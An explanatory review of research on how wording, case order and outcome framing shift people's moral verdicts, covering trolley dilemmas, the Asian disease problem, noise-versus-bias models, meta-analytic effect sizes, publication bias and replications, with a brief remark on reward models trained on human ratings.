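# Instability of human moral judgment under framing, order and outcome effects

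## Moral judgment, noise and bias, and how stability is tested

People often judge the same act differently depending on how someone describes it, which other cases they have just considered, or how it happened to turn out. Psychologists study this instability mostly with short written stories, and philosophers argue over how far it discredits moral judgment.

In the dilemma called Switch, a runaway trolley is heading for five people, and a bystander can pull a lever to send it onto a side track, where it will kill one person instead. Petrinovich and O'Neill (1996), in *Influence of wording and framing effects on moral intuitions*, gave half of their participants moral dilemmas worded in terms of killing and the other half the same dilemmas worded in terms of saving. The outcomes were identical, but the wording strongly influenced what people chose. According to Demaree-Cotton's (2014) summary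 in *Do Framing Effects Make Moral Intuitions Unreliable?*, people were more likely to agree with pulling the lever in Switch when it was described as saving the five than when it was described as killing the one. An online review, *The (un)reliability of moral judgments*, gives a similar pair of wordings from an earlier study, both of which let the reader work out who lives and who dies. In one version, throwing the switch results in the death of the one and doing nothing results in the death of the five. In the other, throwing the switch results in the five "being saved" and doing nothing saves the one.

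The instability of moral judgment matters wherever people's approval serves as the standard for conduct. A hospital that asks the public whether a policy is acceptable will get an answer that depends partly on how the question is worded. Developers of AI systems face the same problem when they train a system on people's ratings of its behavior, often through a reward model (a model that predicts those ratings). If the wording changes the ratings, it also changes the standard the system is trained to meet.

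### Verdicts, noise and bias

A moral judgment here is a person's verdict that an act is right, wrong, permissible or blameworthy, given as a choice or as a rating on a scale. Malle and Robbins (2025), in *Modern Moral Psychology*, describe it as an appraisal in light of moral norms and distinguish several kinds. Quick evaluations of something as good or bad are the simplest. Verdicts of wrongness take more processing, and judgments of blame or character take still more. So answers to "was it wrong?" in one study may differ from answers to "how much blame does she deserve?" in another without anyone having been inconsistent.

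Some researchers define moral judgment more narrowly. Demaree-Cotton leaves Petrinovich and O'Neill's experiment out of her table of results because participants chose a course of action, and a choice may reflect considerations that are not moral. This is a fair caution about the opening example, which shows that wording changes people's choices in a moral dilemma but is weaker evidence that it changes their beliefs about right and wrong.

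Moral judgments can go wrong through noise or bias. Noise is variation in judgments of the same case that has no consistent direction, while bias is a shift in a consistent direction caused by something morally irrelevant. An irrelevant cue is a feature of the presentation or the situation that changes verdicts but not the merits of the act. In *Valence framing effects on moral judgments*, McDonald, Graves and colleagues (2021) distinguish cues in the judge's surroundings, such as a bad smell in the room, from cues in how the options appear on the page, such as their wording or order.

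This use of the terms "noise" and "bias" comes from research on professional judgment. In an interview with McKinsey Quarterly, Olivier Sibony defined noise as "unwanted variability" and gave the example of two doctors who reach different diagnoses, so that at least one of them must be wrong. It is harder to tell which variability is unwanted in moral judgment, because two people who disagree about eating meat may have different values, and neither has necessarily made a mistake like the doctor's. The clearest case of noise is therefore one person answering the same question differently on two occasions for no reason they could give.

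A simple model puts these pieces together:

rating = M + C + E

M is the person's response to the morally relevant features, C is the effect of irrelevant cues, and E is random error. Suppose Anna finds a wallet and keeps the cash, and a colleague rates how wrong this was from 0 to 100. M is higher if the wallet held the owner's address and Anna ignored it. C is the amount the colleague adds because the lunchroom smells bad. E accounts for the difference if the colleague answers 70 on Monday and 64 on Thursday, when neither the facts nor the smell has changed.

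C and E affect averages differently. Across many ratings, the random errors cancel out because some are too high and others too low, but a cue that affects everyone in the same direction still shifts the average, however many people answer. Collecting more ratings therefore reduces noise but not bias. The model is crude because it assumes that a cue adds the same amount to every case, when it might matter more in a hard case than in an easy one. It also treats any unrecorded cue as chance. For example, if half the colleagues ate lunch outdoors and no one wrote that down, the effect of the fish would look like noise.

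### Finding error without an answer key

There is no agreed list of moral truths against which to mark people's verdicts. How, then, could anyone find a mistake?

Noise is easy to detect, even without knowing the correct judgment. *Noise and the Two Kinds of Error*, a passage by Sibony, Daniel Kahneman and Cass Sunstein, compares judgments to shots at a target seen from behind, where the bull's-eye is invisible. The scatter of the holes is as plain from the back as from the front, but a viewer behind the target cannot tell whether a tight cluster is in the right place.

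Showing bias requires a further step, which Demaree-Cotton sets out. Someone who believes both a claim and its denial is wrong about one of them, whatever the truth is. Suppose a person reads the killing version of Switch and says that turning the trolley is wrong. To be consistent, they would have to give the same answer if the story were told in a Scottish accent (her example), because accents have no bearing on wrongness. They would also have to give the same answer to the saving version, provided that it describes the same act. So a person who would call the act wrong under one wording and not wrong under the other has implicitly contradicted themselves. The two verdicts contradict each other only if the two versions do not differ morally.

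Under the consistency test, if two cases do not differ morally, two opposed verdicts on them cannot both be right. McDonald and colleagues conclude that whatever process produced the verdicts went wrong under at least one of the descriptions, "even if we do not know which one". Similarly, if shots at the same target form two clusters in different places, at least one cluster is not centered on the bull's-eye.

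Passing a consistency test does not prove that a person's moral judgment is good. Someone who condemns every act they read about is perfectly consistent. The test can show that a person's judgments contain at least a certain amount of error, but it can't rule out more.

Researchers can also measure inconsistency by degree. In *Fallible but improvable* (2026), participants answered five pairs of morally equivalent cases on a six-point scale. The score for each pair was the distance between the two answers, from 0 to 5, so the total ran from 0 to 25. This scale registers small shifts as well as reversals of verdict. But a raw inconsistency score mixes bias with random error, and a person with no bias would still score above zero because random error alone will make the two answers differ.

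### Who decides what is irrelevant

The weak point of the test is its premise that two cases do not differ morally, because deciding this is itself a moral judgment.

Whether two moral judgments are inconsistent can depend on the moral theory used to assess them, as a comparison of Switch with its companion case, Footbridge, shows. In Footbridge, the same trolley is heading for the same five people, but a bystander can stop it only by pushing a large man into its path. Both cases are sacrificial dilemmas, which ask whether to harm or kill one person to save several. Both, as Lombrozo (2009) notes, trade one life against five, but they differ in the means. Suppose someone approves of pulling the lever but condemns the push. An act utilitarian, who judges acts by their consequences alone, will consider this inconsistent, and so an error, because the consequences are equal. A deontologist, who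 judges acts by rules such as the rule against using a person solely as a means, can consider both judgments sound because the push breaks that rule and pulling the lever does not.

The lecture notes *Framing Effects* reproduce two trolley stories from a 1976 paper by the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson. Edward is the driver of the trolley, and if he does not turn it, he kills five people. Frank is a passenger, and if he does not turn it, he lets the five die. The stories differ by only a few words, but many people think killing is worse than letting die, so for them Edward and Frank face different choices.

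Researchers disagree about which cues are morally irrelevant. Walter Sinnott-Armstrong, who argues that framing makes moral intuitions unreliable, treats it as irrelevant whether the story is about "you" or a stranger called Jim. Demaree-Cotton objects that readers know a good deal about their own motives, abilities and likely remorse, but nothing about Jim's. Order seems more clearly irrelevant, since reading about an act second cannot make the act worse, but *Framing Effects* raises the possibility that one case draws attention to a relevant feature of the next, so the changed verdict might be an improvement.

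*The (un)reliability of moral judgments* acknowledges that calling a factor irrelevant is already part of a moral theory, but adds that some factors seem irrelevant on a very wide range of theories. That seems the right way to use the test. It is strong when nearly every theory agrees that a factor is irrelevant, as with accents or truly equivalent descriptions, and weaker when fewer do. Any estimate of how much moral judgment is error also depends on this agreement.

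### Different people or the same people

Researchers can collect verdicts for the test in two ways. In a between-subjects design, different people see different versions, while in a within-subjects design, each person sees every version.

*Framing Effect in the Trolley Problem and Footbridge Dilemma* describes a large between-subjects experiment in which researchers randomly assigned 591 undergraduates to 12 groups, one for each combination of two cases (Switch or Footbridge), three wordings (positive, neutral or negative) and two numbers of workers in danger (5 or 15). The number of workers is morally relevant under most moral theories, so it belongs to M, while the wording belongs to C. Because assignment was random, the groups should hold much the same moral views on average, so a gap in judgments between two groups whose scenarios differ only in wording is evidence of bias.

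Most studies in the field use a between-subjects design, in which each participant sees only one version. Among the articles on positive and negative wording that McDonald and colleagues collected, 86 used this design and 19 used a within-subjects design. Participants who see only one version can't make their answers match across versions, but they also give no second answer to compare with the first.

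Demaree-Cotton imagines an experiment in which 90% of people call an act right under one description and 20% do under another. She infers that a randomly chosen participant had a 70% chance of being someone whose answer depended on the description. McDonald and colleagues reject this inference because the gap between the groups gives only the minimum share of people whose answers depend on the wording. Suppose that 60% of one group call pulling the lever permissible, and 40% of a second group do when given a different wording. These figures could arise if a fifth of people followed the wording and the rest ignored it, but also if everyone changed their verdict with the wording, 60% in the expected direction and 40% in the opposite one. The gap estimates the actual share only if nobody changes in the opposite direction.

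Demaree-Cotton also points out that a 20% figure could mean that everyone is swayed about a fifth of the time, or that a fifth of people are swayed every time. Both would produce the same group average. As she says, the second possibility is more worrying, because one might belong to the fifth who are always off track.

Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2021), in *Moral framing effects within subjects*, conclude that between-subjects designs alone cannot accurately estimate the extent of moral framing effects. If the same person answers both versions, a researcher can see whether that person's verdict changed, but it is harder to see why. Suppose people are so unsure about Switch that each answers almost at random, with a 60% chance of saying "permissible" under the saving wording and a 40% chance under the killing wording. If their two answers are independent, 52% of them will give different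 verdicts on the two versions, but 48% would also give different verdicts if they read the saving version twice. The bias shows in the direction of the changes, since 36% change their verdict in the direction the wording favors and 16% change it in the opposite direction. A within-subjects study therefore needs a comparison in which people judge an unchanged case again, and even then a single change by one person is weak evidence that wording caused it.

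Showing participants both versions also creates problems. They may recognize the second story and repeat their first answer to look consistent, which hides the bias, or the first version may affect how they interpret the second. Researchers can vary the order between participants or leave days between the versions, but neither method guarantees that the first version won't influence the second answer.

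### The size of an effect, and the studies that go missing

Studies use different scales, so researchers usually compare the sizes of shifts using Cohen's d, the difference between two group averages measured in standard deviations. A standard deviation is roughly how far individual ratings typically fall from their average. By convention, a d of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

Suppose people rate the acceptability of pulling the lever from 0 to 100, and the saving wording adds 5 points while the killing wording subtracts 5. If a separate group reads each wording, the two average ratings will differ by 10 points. Suppose also that people's settled views vary with a standard deviation of 16 points and that random error has a standard deviation of 12. The squares add up (256 + 144 = 400), so ratings within each group have a standard deviation of 20, and d is 10/20, or 0.5. This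 is a "medium" effect, but the two groups' ratings still overlap a great deal. If ratings follow the usual bell curve, a random reader of the saving version will give a higher rating than a random reader of the killing version about 64% of the time, compared with 50% if the wording had no effect.

If the same people instead rate both versions, researchers usually divide the average change by the standard deviation of the individual changes. Each person's settled view cancels out of their change score, leaving only the random error in the two answers, which has a standard deviation of about 17. As a result, d rises to 0.59, although the wording still shifts the average rating by 10 points. For this reason, McDonald and colleagues analyze the two designs separately and warn against comparing their d values directly.

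A last difficulty is publication bias, the tendency for studies with larger effects to be published more often than studies with smaller ones. It inflates any average over the published literature, and the distortion is greatest for small studies. In the example above, the true gap is 10 points, but with 20 people in each group the observed gap has to reach about 13 to pass the conventional test of statistical significance. If journals accepted only significant results, every published study of that size would exaggerate the effect, with a d of roughly 0.65 or more, even if every researcher were honest. Researchers who try several analyses and report only the one that gives a significant result add to the exaggeration.

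Researchers check for publication bias with a funnel plot, which places each study by its effect size and precision. Large, precise studies cluster near the top. Small ones spread out below, and without publication bias they should spread evenly to both sides, like an upside-down funnel. A gap where small studies with small effects belong suggests that such studies were done but not published. One correction, called trim-and-fill, adds hypothetical studies until the plot is symmetrical and then recalculates the average. The result is an educated guess, because small studies may show larger effects for reasons other than publication bias, such as using harder cases, and the correction cannot distinguish those studies from ones that were published because their effects were large.

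## How wording changes moral verdicts

Research on framing effects (changes in judgment caused by describing the same facts in different words) grew out of a short questionnaire about an epidemic. In *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, Tversky and Kahneman (1981) asked university students to imagine that the United States was preparing for a disease that would probably kill 600 people. One group chose between programs A and B for fighting the disease, and another group chose between C and D.

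| Group | Sure program | Risky program | Chose the sure program |
|---|---|---|---|
| 152 students, "saved" wording | A: 200 people will be saved | B: a 1/3 chance that all 600 will be saved, and a 2/3 chance that no one will | 72% |
| 155 students, "die" wording | C: 400 people will die | D: a 1/3 chance that nobody will die, and a 2/3 chance that all 600 will | 22% |

A and C are the same program, because if 200 of the 600 people live, the other 400 die. B and D are also the same, since saving everyone means nobody dies. All four programs have the same expected number of survivors, because a one-third chance of saving 600 people averages out to 200. A person can reasonably prefer either the sure result or the gamble. In *Life-or-Death Framing of Public-Health Policy in a Pandemic*, Gaines (2025) calls risk aversion "a taste, not an error". But anyone who prefers A to B should also prefer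 C to D.

The students' answers differed by 50 percentage points between the two descriptions, which suggests that at least half of such students would choose differently if given the other description. Tversky and Kahneman found the same reversal among university faculty and physicians.

### Prospect theory

Tversky and Kahneman explained the reversal with prospect theory, their account of how people choose under risk. In this theory, people first form a picture of the problem and then evaluate the options within that picture.

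The wording of a choice suggests a reference point, an outcome that counts as neutral. People treat anything better as a gain and anything worse as a loss. "200 people will be saved" suggests a reference point where all 600 are dead, so each survivor is a gain. Describing the same outcome as "400 people will die" suggests one where everyone is alive, so each death is a loss.

In the evaluation phase, each further gain or loss matters less than the one before. The difference between winning $10 and winning $20 feels larger than the difference between $110 and $120, and the same holds for losses. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the felt value of a number of lives is its square root:

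- Saving 200 people for sure is worth √200, or about 14.1. Saving all 600 is worth about 24.5, but a one-third chance of that is worth only 8.2. The sure program wins.
- Losing 400 people for sure is worth −√400, or −20. Losing all 600 is worth about −24.5, and a two-thirds chance of that is worth −16.3. The gamble wins.

With any value curve that flattens in both directions, people avoid risk when they see gains and seek it when they see losses. In prospect theory, people also give moderate and high probabilities less weight than their numerical values, but give certainty its full weight. This makes a sure rescue even more attractive and sure deaths even harder to accept.

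The theory's best-known claim, that losses weigh more heavily than equal gains, does not help explain this result. Both programs in the "die" version involve only losses, so doubling the weight of losses would leave their ranking unchanged.

This explanation of the pattern does not justify it. A flattening curve makes some sense for money, since another $10 is less useful to a rich person, but it is much harder to defend for lives, because the six-hundredth victim loses as much as the first.

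### Saving and killing

The disease problem depends on attitudes to risk, but wording also affects judgments when no risk is involved, as in Switch, where every outcome is certain. Petrinovich and O'Neill had participants rate their agreement with throwing the switch on a scale from −5 to +5. The average was +0.65 (mild agreement) when the options mentioned the people who would be saved and −0.78 (mild disagreement) when they mentioned the people who would die. The effect of wording in their experiments was not always large, and sometimes it did not appear.

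Prospect theory predicts the opposite shift. If losses weigh more than gains, the difference between five deaths and one should matter more than the difference between five rescues and one. Describing the outcomes as deaths should therefore make people more willing to throw the switch, but it made them less willing. A simpler explanation is that people judge an act partly by the result mentioned next to it. Throwing a switch "which will result in the death" of someone sounds like killing, even if doing nothing would result in more deaths.

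Horvath and Wiegmann isolated this kind of wording more cleanly in a later experiment, reported in *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*. In their story, Carl sees a shark swimming toward five swimmers. He can divert it by making loud noises, but it will then kill a fisherman who is in the water between them. All participants read that diverting the shark would save the five and kill the fisherman, then rated the claim that Carl should make the noises, "which will result in" either the five swimmers being saved or the fisherman being killed.

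Laypeople agreed significantly more with the claim when it ended with the rescue. Horvath and Wiegmann had registered their plan before collecting the data, so they could not pick a favorable analysis afterward. They also asked what Carl *should* do, which partly answers the complaint that framing studies measure choices and not moral judgments. Wording had no significant effect on moral philosophers in the shark case, but it did sway them in a disease-style problem.

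### Who acts, and which word the question uses

Some studies keep the facts the same but change who acts. Nadelhoffer and Feltz (2008) asked undergraduates about Switch. When the bystander was "you", 65% said throwing the switch was permissible, compared with 90% when he was "John".

Tobia, Buckwalter and Stich (2013), in *Moral intuitions*, tried the same change with a case in which soldiers are about to shoot twenty captives. If a visitor shoots one captive, the soldiers' captain will let the others go. Among 40 undergraduates, 19% said that "you" were morally obligated to shoot, and 53% said that "Jim" was. Among 62 professional philosophers the difference was reversed, with 36% for "you" and 9% for "Jim". It was also reversed among 49 philosophers who judged Switch, of whom 89% called the act permissible for "you" and 64% for "John".

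An effect that changes direction between groups would be interesting if it were real, but these samples are very small. The undergraduates' percentages fit 4 people out of 21 and 10 out of 19. If one more student in the "you" group had said yes, the difference would not have been statistically significant by the usual test.

Larger studies have not supported the effect. Cova and colleagues failed to reproduce Nadelhoffer and Feltz's result in 2018, according to FORRT's *The Actor–Observer Bias and Moral Intuitions*, an entry in an online atlas of replications. Horvath and Wiegmann also found no significant effect in laypeople or philosophers and concluded that it probably does not exist. This makes the dispute over whether the agent's identity is morally relevant less pressing, since that identity may not change people's judgments.

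Researchers also word the question itself differently. O'Hara, Sinnott-Armstrong and Sinnott-Armstrong (2010), in *Wording effects in moral judgments*, had 740 people judge 15 short cases. Each person used a single word to rate every act, on a nine-point scale where higher numbers meant stronger condemnation. The average rating was 5.81 for "wrong", 5.80 for "inappropriate", 5.59 for "forbidden" and 5.45 for "blameworthy". Half of the participants saw "morally" before the word, which lowered the overall average from 5.76 to 5.57.

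The choice of word made no detectable difference in cases about deceit, harm or bad luck. It mattered more for victimless offenses such as incest and for disgusting eating habits. People judged the victimless acts less blameworthy than wrong, for example. Even there, the average ratings stayed on the same side of the midpoint, so the word changed how strongly people condemned an act but not whether they did. O'Hara and colleagues concluded that researchers can compare studies that use different words.

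These differences are not clear evidence of bias, because wrongness and blame are different judgments. "Forbid" and "not allow" are a better test of bias because they mean the same thing. O'Hara and colleagues cite a 1999 meta-analysis of attitude surveys, which found that people are reluctant to forbid things but readily decline to allow them.

The language of the story can also matter. Costa and colleagues (2014), in *Your Morals Depend on Language*, found that people were more willing to push the man in Footbridge when they read the case in a foreign language. A foreign language may dull the story's emotional force. Poor comprehension could also raise approval by making answers more random, since few people normally approve of pushing him. But random answers should also lower approval of pulling the lever in Switch, and that approval hardly changed.

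### The size of the effect across studies

McDonald and colleagues pooled the published experiments on positive and negative wording. They found 3,613 articles and kept 109, which covered 146 experiments and 49,564 participants. Each experiment had to present a moral case in both positive and negative wording, with the same expected outcome. The cases could involve harm, unfairness, dishonesty, social duties or purity.

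The average effect was d = 0.50 in between-subjects experiments, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.44 to 0.57. In within-subjects experiments it was 0.67, with an interval from 0.45 to 0.89. The higher figure does not show that wording moves people more when they see both versions, because researchers calculate d differently in the two designs. If ratings vary equally under both wordings, the two figures are related as follows:

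d (within) = d (between) / √(2(1 − r))

When the correlation between a person's two answers (r) is 0.72, the same shift produces a d of 0.50 in one design and 0.67 in the other. The two averages could therefore describe the same effect.

Effects also varied a great deal from study to study. In a simpler version of their between-subjects analysis, McDonald and colleagues estimated that the true effects had a variance of 0.10 (a standard deviation of about 0.32). If the true effects follow a bell curve around 0.50, most lie between roughly −0.1 and 1.1, so some wordings may have no effect while others have a very large one.

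McDonald and colleagues looked for features that might explain this variation, using only the between-subjects experiments because there were too few of the other kind:

| Comparison | Average d | Significant difference? |
|---|---|---|
| Human lives at risk / not at risk | 0.51 / 0.43 | No |
| Original disease problem / all other cases | 0.55 / 0.46 | Yes |
| Original disease problem / modified versions of it | 0.54 / 0.53 | No |
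| Students / other participants | 0.52 / 0.46 | No |
| In person / online | 0.50 / 0.50 | No |

The meta-analysis could not test whether the effect differs between men and women, because 39% of the effect sizes came from studies that did not report the proportion of each. It also could not test whether the effect depends on pairing a risky option with a certain one, because most of the experiments did so.

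This last problem points to the main limit of the meta-analysis, which is its heavy reliance on the disease problem. Of the 243 effect sizes in the comparison of cases, 116 came from the original disease problem and 91 from modified versions, or 85% in total. Only 36 came from other kinds of moral case. The reported averages imply that these 36 had an average d of around 0.3. That figure is rough, because the statistical model does not weight all results equally, but it suggests that the headline average overstates the effect in moral cases unrelated to epidemics.

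The disease problem also asks for a choice, so Demaree-Cotton leaves it out of her review. She notes that questions about preferences and decisions seem to produce larger framing effects than questions about moral beliefs. McDonald and colleagues excluded studies that asked only for a choice or a preference, but they counted a medical decision made on someone else's behalf as a moral judgment. Under Demaree-Cotton's narrower definition, most of their evidence would not concern moral judgment.

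Publication bias is another reason to doubt the figure of 0.50. The funnel plot showed few small studies with small effects and a conspicuous line of studies right at the threshold of statistical significance. McDonald and colleagues suspected that journals had preferred significant results, or that researchers had adjusted their analyses until their results were significant. The trim-and-fill correction added 93 hypothetical studies and reduced the average effect to d = 0.22 (interval 0.16 to 0.28).

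On a yes-or-no question, a d of 0.50 would mean that 60 of 100 people who read the favorable wording approve of an act, compared with 40 of 100 who read the unfavorable one. This assumes that attitudes follow a bell curve and that people approve when their attitude is above the midpoint between the two groups' averages. The two groups' curves would overlap by 80%. With a d of 0.22, 54 and 46 of 100 would approve, and the curves would overlap by 91%. At that size, a random reader of the favorable wording would give a higher rating than a random reader of the unfavorable one only 56% of the time.

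A shift of this size would be invisible in a conversation between two people. It could still decide a close referendum.

### Large replications

Replications published regardless of their results can help check the correction, because no studies are missing from them. *Investigating Variation in Replicability* (Klein and colleagues, 2014) describes the Many Labs project, in which research teams repeated 13 psychological experiments, including the disease problem, with 36 samples and 6,344 participants in total. The framing effect appeared again, but according to Gaines it was only somewhat more than half as large as in 1981.

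That is still a large effect. By a standard conversion for two-way choices, the original gap between 72% and 22% corresponds to a d of about 1.2, so somewhat more than half of it is at least 0.6, nearly three times the meta-analysis's corrected average of 0.22. That average is therefore almost certainly too low for the disease problem. It may be closer to the truth for other moral cases, where there are far fewer experiments.

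In September and October 2020, Gaines tested the problem on 1,000 Americans who had been living with a version of it, the COVID-19 pandemic. Gaines asked them to imagine being in charge of their state's pandemic policy. In the scenario, lifting all restrictions would cause 600 deaths a week, and they had to choose between a sure and a risky way of relaxing the rules more gradually. The share choosing the sure option differed by only about 5 percentage points between the "save" and "deaths" wordings, which could easily be due to chance.

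Other evidence counts against the idea that people resist framing when a decision feels real. Gaines compared his result with 11 other estimates from 2020. Most were at least as large as the Many Labs result, though none matched the original, and naming COVID-19 rather than an unspecified disease made little difference. Otterbring and colleagues (2021) also found the effect with both real and hypothetical diseases, according to FORRT's *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*. In Gaines's own survey, the gap was about 20 points among the 134 people who said that a friend, relative or co-worker had died of COVID-19, which was larger than among the other respondents. That subgroup was too small to rule out chance, but the result gives no sign that personal experience makes people less susceptible to the wording.

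### Whether the two wordings mean the same thing

Critics of framing studies argue that the two descriptions in a typical pair do not present the same case, because readers infer more from a sentence than its literal meaning.

The psychologist David Mandel applied this argument to the disease problem. In everyday speech, "200 people will be saved" can mean that *at least* 200 will be. On this reading, program A might save more than 200 people, while more than 400 might die under program C, leaving fewer than 200 saved. A reader who likes A and dislikes C would then be consistent.

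Mandel tested the idea by adding the word "exactly". With the original wording, 58% chose the sure option in the "saved" version and 26% in the "die" version. With "exactly", the figures were 59% and 43%, so the gap fell from 32 points to 16. But each version had only about 38 readers, so a fall of that size could well have been due to chance.

Joseph Simmons and Leif Nelson repeated the experiment with about 98 people per version in *Exactly* (2013), a post on their research blog. They found a strong framing effect even with "exactly" in the text. Their colleague Uri Simonsohn had used the word for years in a classroom version. In his two most recent years, with 250 students, 63% chose to save exactly 200 people for sure, while 25% chose to let exactly 400 die. The "at least" reading may contribute to the original result, but it cannot account for most of it.

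An older finding also counts against Mandel's explanation. Tversky and Kahneman described an epidemic entirely in terms of deaths, and most people preferred a program with a 10% chance of losing 75 lives to one with an 8% chance of losing 100. Others read that there was a 10% chance that the disease was carried by a dangerous virus. If it was, one program would mean a sure loss of 75 lives and the other an 80% chance of losing 100. The overall chances were still 10% of losing 75 lives and 8% of losing 100, but this group preferred the program that might lose 100. Interpreting "75" as "at least 75" would not explain the change, since both versions describe a loss of 75 lives.

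The framing effect may also depend on what the sentence leaves out. "Exactly 200 will be saved" leaves readers to work out what happens to the other 400. Gaines's "save" version mentioned saving "200 of those 600 people", which made the arithmetic more obvious, and his framing effect nearly vanished. He doubts that the clearer arithmetic was the main reason, because the answers that departed most from the 1981 results came from people who read the "deaths" version. The shark story is better evidence on this point because every reader learned about both the five swimmers and the fisherman, and the last few words of the question still changed laypeople's ratings.

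A subtler form of the objection is that wording can carry information because speakers choose it for a reason. An official who announces that a program will save 200 people seems to be recommending it, and one who announces that it will leave 400 dead seems to be warning against it. A listener who follows this apparent advice is behaving sensibly, at least if the official knows more than they do. In an experiment, though, researchers assign the wording at random, so it gives no guidance about the program. Whether a reader who follows it makes a moral error or reasonably trusts a speaker depends on what the reader could be expected to know.

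If people gave different answers because they took the two versions to convey different facts, they should be able to defend those answers. Gaines quotes Kahneman's recollection that Tversky gave the disease problem to public-health officials, who were as susceptible as anyone else. When they learned of the inconsistency, they responded with "embarrassed silence". This is only an anecdote, but it suggests that the officials had not inferred different facts from the wording.

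McDonald and colleagues reply that critics would have to make the objection pair by pair, and that it does not change the measured size of the effects. Both points are correct, but the size of a shift does not measure how much of it is error. If some pairs do convey different information, part of the average d reflects reasonable responses to that difference.

It is hard to say whether people make a mistake when they judge the save and kill wordings differently. A reader of Horvath and Wiegmann's article suggested that "killed" might lead people to imagine that Carl wants the fisherman dead. Horvath and Wiegmann answered that nothing in the story suggests this, so anyone who imagined it had misread the case. The reader then pointed out that acts meant to kill are usually wrong, so people who are sensitive to the word "kill" are responding to something morally relevant. Horvath and Wiegmann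 agreed that this sensitivity might be a good rule of thumb that gives biased answers in certain cases. On that view, laypeople's ratings of the shark case are mistakes, but they come from a habit that serves people well when the speaker describes the act honestly.

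## How earlier cases and side-by-side comparison change moral verdicts

People can also change their verdict on a case when its wording stays the same. In an order effect, the cases or facts they considered beforehand change the verdict.

The best-known example involves Switch and Footbridge. In 2008, Lanteri, Chelini and Rizzello asked people to judge both cases, in one order or the other. Wiegmann, Okan and Nagel (2011), in *Order Effects in Moral Judgments*, give the percentages who found each act acceptable:

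| Case | Judged first | Judged second |
|---|---|---|
| Switch | 94% | 78% |
| Footbridge | 46% | 48% |

Reading Footbridge first made people less willing to accept Switch, but reading Switch first hardly changed their judgments of Footbridge. Wiegmann and colleagues found the same asymmetry when they reanalyzed Petrinovich and O'Neill's data. On a scale from −5 to +5, average agreement with throwing the switch was 2.9 when Switch came first and 1.5 when it followed two medical cases in which killing a healthy person would save five patients. Ratings of the medical cases were almost the same in either order.

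In these studies, people approved of Switch less strongly, but on average they still approved. Wiegmann and colleagues tested whether order could reverse the verdict. They suspected that people carry a verdict over more readily between similar cases, so they placed three intermediate cases between Footbridge and Switch, each only slightly different from its neighbors. In every case, a train is heading for three workers, and a man named Karl can save them in a way that kills one bystander. Fifty people rated, from 1 to 6, whether Karl should act. Half went through the cases from Footbridge to Switch, and the other half went in the opposite order.

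People who judged Switch first gave it an average rating of 4.08, while those who judged it last gave it 2.68. About seven in ten of the first group thought Karl should throw the switch, and a similar share of the second group thought he should not. Both groups gave Footbridge an average rating of 2.16.

Disapproval carried over to later cases more often than approval did. Of the 20 people who began by disapproving of the push in Footbridge, only 3 approved when they later reached Switch. Of the 17 who began by approving of Switch, 11 disapproved when they later reached Footbridge.

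These figures are imprecise because each group had only 25 people. The 95% confidence interval for the drop in Switch is about 0.6 to 2.2 points, and the identical averages for Footbridge are compatible with a true shift of up to 0.7 points in either direction. The experiment also did not vary how similar the cases were. People who reached Switch last had already judged four cases instead of one, which might explain the unusually large effect equally well.

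### Why disapproval carries over

People's wish to be consistent with their last answer seems to explain only part of the order effect. Someone who has just refused to kill one person to save several in Footbridge may feel awkward about agreeing to it in Switch a minute later. But the same wish should push people who have just accepted the trade in Switch to accept it in Footbridge, and there is little sign that it does.

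Wiegmann and colleagues suggest a way to repair this explanation. People feel a need to justify prohibitions but rarely permissions. For example, parents tell a child why knives are off limits but not why breathing is allowed. Someone who rejects the push may therefore settle on a principle such as "You must not kill an innocent person", which also rules out pulling the lever in Switch. Someone who approves of Switch may not think of any principle and so has none to apply to the next case.

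Lanteri and colleagues favored an emotional explanation. Brain-imaging research had linked cases like Footbridge to stronger emotional processing than cases like Switch. A strong reaction to the push could keep verdicts on Footbridge stable and also influence later verdicts on Switch, while calm reflection on Switch would do little to weaken the reaction to the push. They acknowledged that this explanation needed direct testing.

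Alex Wiegmann and Michael Waldmann later proposed that the causal structure of the cases matters. As Leloup, Meert and Samson (2018) explain the idea in *Moral Judgments Depend on Information Presentation*, Footbridge is unambiguous because the five can be saved only by killing the man. Switch is more ambiguous because turning the trolley saves the five whether or not it then hits anyone. A reader can therefore think of Switch mainly as a rescue, but is more likely to notice the killing after reading Footbridge.

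In *Let's not get ahead of ourselves*, Rehren and Blunden (2024) point to evidence for another possibility, that people update their beliefs after reading one of the cases but not the other.

Whether the order effect is an error depends on which explanation is right. A lingering bad mood from Footbridge would bias people's verdict on Switch, but noticing a death they had overlooked could improve it. All of the explanations predict that people will judge Switch more harshly after Footbridge, so repeating that experiment would not show which one is right.

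### Professional philosophers

Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, found order effects of about the same size in professional philosophers and two groups of non-philosophers. If inexperience caused these effects, they should have been weaker in the philosophers, who think about such cases for a living. The cases included trolley problems, pairs that differed only in luck, and pairs that contrasted doing harm with allowing it, such as snatching a life preserver from a drowning person or failing to offer one's own. Among philosophers, 73% rated a Footbridge-type case and a Switch-type case the same when the Footbridge type came first, compared with 54% when it came second.

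The order of the cases also seemed to affect the philosophers' general principles. Later in the questionnaire, Schwitzgebel and Cushman asked about the doctrine of double effect, which holds that killing someone as a means of saving others is worse than doing so as a side effect of saving them. The doctrine is a standard defense of treating Switch and Footbridge differently. Of the philosophers who had seen the Switch type first, 62% supported it, compared with only 46% of those who had seen the Footbridge type first. The philosophers may have chosen the principle that fitted the verdicts they had just given.

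In *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015) then looked for conditions that would weaken the effect. They recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy, nearly all PhDs, and 921 people with graduate degrees in other subjects. Everyone judged Switch and either a version of Footbridge or a case called Drop, in which a lever opens a trapdoor and drops the man in front of the trolley. Ratings ran from 1 (extremely morally good) to 7 (extremely morally bad), with 4 as neutral.

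| Case | Average when judged first | Average when judged second | Cohen's d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch | 3.2 | 4.2 | 0.62 |
| Drop | 4.8 | 4.3 | 0.31 |
| Footbridge | 5.5 | 5.2 | 0.18 |

The average rating for Switch moved from the good side of neutral to the bad side when it came after Footbridge. People also judged Footbridge slightly less harshly after Switch, an effect that earlier studies were probably too small to detect. The asymmetry is therefore a matter of degree, and any explanation that rules out any effect of Switch on Footbridge is too strong.

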